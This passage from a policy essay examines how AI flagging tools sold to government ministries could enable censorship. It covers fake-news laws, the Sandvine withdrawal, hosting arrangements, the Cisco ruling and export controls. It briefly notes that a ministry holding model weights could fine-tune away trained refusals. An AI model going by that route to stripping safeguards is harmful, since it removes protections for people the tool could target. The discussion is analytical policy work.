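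India's 2023 rule depended on what the official fact-check unit had "identified" as false. Under a rule like that, the ministry's public reply could itself count as the identification. Platforms might then remove every matching post without being asked, and the ministry would not have broken its promise. To correct this drafting mistake, Term 2 needs another sentence: "The Ministry will not take any step that gives a platform a legal reason to remove a statement." In practice, the ministry would have to publish the facts about the pensions without declaring any post false.

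Pakistan's law is harder to address in a contract, because it also covers people who have "reason to believe" that a statement is false. Once the ministry has published its reply, a prosecutor could argue that everyone who repeats the rumour had reason to believe it was false. No contract can prevent this, because the reply is public. But a newspaper's correction would create the same risk, and pensioners need somebody to correct the rumour. The developer should find out how prosecutors have used the law before it signs, but this risk alone doesn't justify refusing.

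In Thailand, the ministry could not honestly sign the contract. The cabinet's one-hour rule would require officials to get false content removed, which term 2 forbids, and a contract can't release officials from a legal duty. Term 6 at least reveals this conflict before anyone uses the tool. The developer should then decline unless the government exempts the project from the rule.

### What happened when Sandvine withdrew

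A seller's right to withdraw helps people only if the product stops working when the seller leaves. The Canadian company Sandvine sold equipment for *deep packet inspection*, which examines internet traffic and can block particular websites. In February 2024, the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American goods and technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), governments had used Sandvine's products for mass web monitoring and censorship, and to target activists and dissidents.

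The listing quickly led Sandvine to replace its leadership, set up an ethics committee to vet sales and promise to leave non-democratic countries. By October 2024 it had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24, and the department took it off the list. *Proceed with caution* (2024), by Access Now, a digital rights group that had campaigned for the listing, warned against treating removal after only eight months as a precedent. Outsiders also had trouble checking the withdrawals. Sandvine did not respond when a journalist asked which countries it had left or was leaving, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sandvine to withdraw from 56 countries following US sanctions*.

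Egypt was the hardest case. The company, which had renamed itself AppLogic Networks, promised to leave by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other organisations wrote to the company, saying they had seen no proof that it had left completely (CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026)). They asked what equipment remained in Egypt and how the company was disabling it. AppLogic had also cancelled a meeting with Egyptian groups at the last minute, citing concerns about staff safety.

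Egypt still blocks at least 630 websites, according to the letter. In February 2025 it blocked the news site Zawia3, and then its replacement address. This doesn't prove that Sandvine's equipment is still in use, since Egypt could be using another supplier's. Nobody outside the company and the Egyptian government can tell whether Sandvine's withdrawal made any difference to Egyptian readers.

### When the developer doesn't run the model

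An AI developer that runs the model on its own computers can do better than Sandvine, because it can cut off access within minutes. For the same reason, the State Department advised sellers to offer access through the cloud instead of installing products on the customer's premises. Ministries often want the model installed on their own premises, which is reasonable because they may not want a foreign company to see their files.

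| Safeguard | Developer runs the model | Ministry runs a licensed copy | Ministry downloads public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, outside sources, full evidence | Developer enforces them | Ministry can edit or remove them | Ministry decides |
| No author names | Developer can filter them out | Ministry can put them back | Ministry decides |
| Logs | Developer holds them | Auditor has to visit the machines | None, unless national law requires them |
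| Tests with embarrassing statements | Auditor can run them unannounced | Auditor needs access to the ministry's version | Anyone can test the original model, but not the ministry's version |
| Contract terms | Developer can cut off a customer who breaks them | Developer can sue or refuse to renew | Only the licence applies |
| Suspension | Immediate | When the licence key expires | Impossible |

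For a licensed copy, the State Department suggested keys that customers have to renew, so that the product stops working if the seller refuses renewal. This gives the developer some power unless someone at the ministry removes the check. The developer can also refuse to supply updates, but that is a weak threat because a flagging tool takes its facts from the reference source. A two-year-old model would still find current critics if it had the latest press releases.

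Developers can also train a model to refuse certain work, and this training stays with the model wherever it runs. But a ministry that has the weights can train the model further, which might undo the refusals. Waight's team shifted Llama 2's answers about China's government by training it on a small amount of additional text, though they weren't trying to remove refusals.

One advantage of public weights is that researchers can run the original model as often as they like and publish the biases they find without the developer's permission. But they still can't see the ministry's prompt, its archive or what it does with the flags, and these usually determine whether the tool censors anyone.

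With a downloaded model, most of the remaining protection comes from people who never dealt with the developer. Platforms control access to their data, can insist on a written legal basis before they remove a post, and can tell the person who posted it where the demand came from. Courts can strike down the law, as the Bombay High Court did. A national law could also require the ministry to publish its criteria and keep a log, whatever software it used. These protections are weakest in the countries that need them most. The Global Network Initiative admits in *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* that principled companies and joint campaigning may fail to improve what governments do, especially in difficult countries.

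### Suing the supplier

If the safeguards fail and the driver goes to prison, the driver might want to sue the developer. In the United States this became much harder on 23 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, accused the American company Cisco of developing surveillance technology that allowed the Chinese government to identify and catch them, and of aiding torture, forced labour and other abuses.

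The plaintiffs in the Cisco case relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court left open a small possibility that judges could recognise new kinds of claim under the statute, but it has now ruled that out by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress should create such claims, partly because they can disrupt foreign relations. By eight votes to one, the court also held that a 1991 law on torture victims doesn't cover people who help a torturer, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. The court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

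Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* objects that no federal court can now effectively examine such claims. That is a serious loss for victims of torture, but it changes less for the driver. The 2004 case was also about an arbitrary detention, and the plaintiff lost. Someone held for 12 days over a post would have had a poor chance of winning even before June.

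A contract could partly fill the gap. American and English law both allow a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce it, so the developer's contract with a ministry could require the developer to suspend the ministry for breaking term 2, and let authors sue if it didn't. Developers would probably resist, since this right would expose them to claims from thousands of strangers. But a developer that refused would be admitting that the ban protects authors only when the company chooses to enforce it.

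Criminal law is another route in some countries. A French court indicted four executives of the surveillance company Amesys, later called Nexa Technologies, in 2021 for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt. They deny the charges, and the cases were still open in May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). Much of the conduct dates from the late 2000s, so prosecution is a real threat but a very slow process.

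### Export controls

Export controls can stop a sale before it does harm, but at present they would rarely stop this kind. In 2024 America's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring licences for a wide range of exports to the intelligence agencies of more than 40 countries, as well as new limits on facial recognition. Two years later the rules were still not final. Six members of Congress from both parties complained in a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) that intelligence agencies in many countries could still legally buy advanced American AI. Finishing the rules would help only a little here, because a ministry of information is not usually an intelligence agency. The members also want foreign surveillance companies to swear to their American suppliers that they have no intelligence agencies as clients outside a list of trusted countries. A similar statement from resellers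 would strengthen term 7.

The United States briefly planned to restrict exports of AI models themselves. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of models that took at least $10^{26}$ computational operations to train. It exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models weaker than the best public ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule would therefore not have required a licence to export the small Llama model in the "Peer Review" monitoring code. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and stopped enforcing it, but had not formally repealed it by mid-2026. The administration's policy is to export American AI, including models, to every country that joins its "AI alliance" (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review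 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026)).

European law comes closer to covering the ministry's tool. Since 2021, exporters have had to notify the authorities if they know a customer intends to use a "cyber-surveillance item" for internal repression or serious human rights violations, even if the item isn't on a control list. The authorities can then require a licence. Internal repression includes arbitrary detention, so jailing the driver could qualify. But the item must also be "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), this means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design. The rule therefore doesn't cover a general language model, but it might cover a complete system that uses one to follow critics.

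It is also uncertain whether reading public posts is "covert". Under the guidelines, collecting data in public can count if somebody uses it for purposes the people concerned don't know about. The driver expected strangers to read the post, but probably not a program that reports to the government. Oddly, a ministry that published its criteria might escape the rule, since its surveillance would no longer be secret.

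Exporters must look into what the customer plans, but they have to notify the authorities only if they learn that misuse is intended, not merely possible. The arms research institute SIPRI found in 2024 that the rule had seen little use, probably because exporters didn't understand how to apply it. Human Rights Watch later asked all 27 EU member states for their export records. The incomplete answers showed surveillance technology going from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The European Commission was due to start evaluating the law by September 2026 and could use the evaluation to settle whether the law covers AI that reads public posts.
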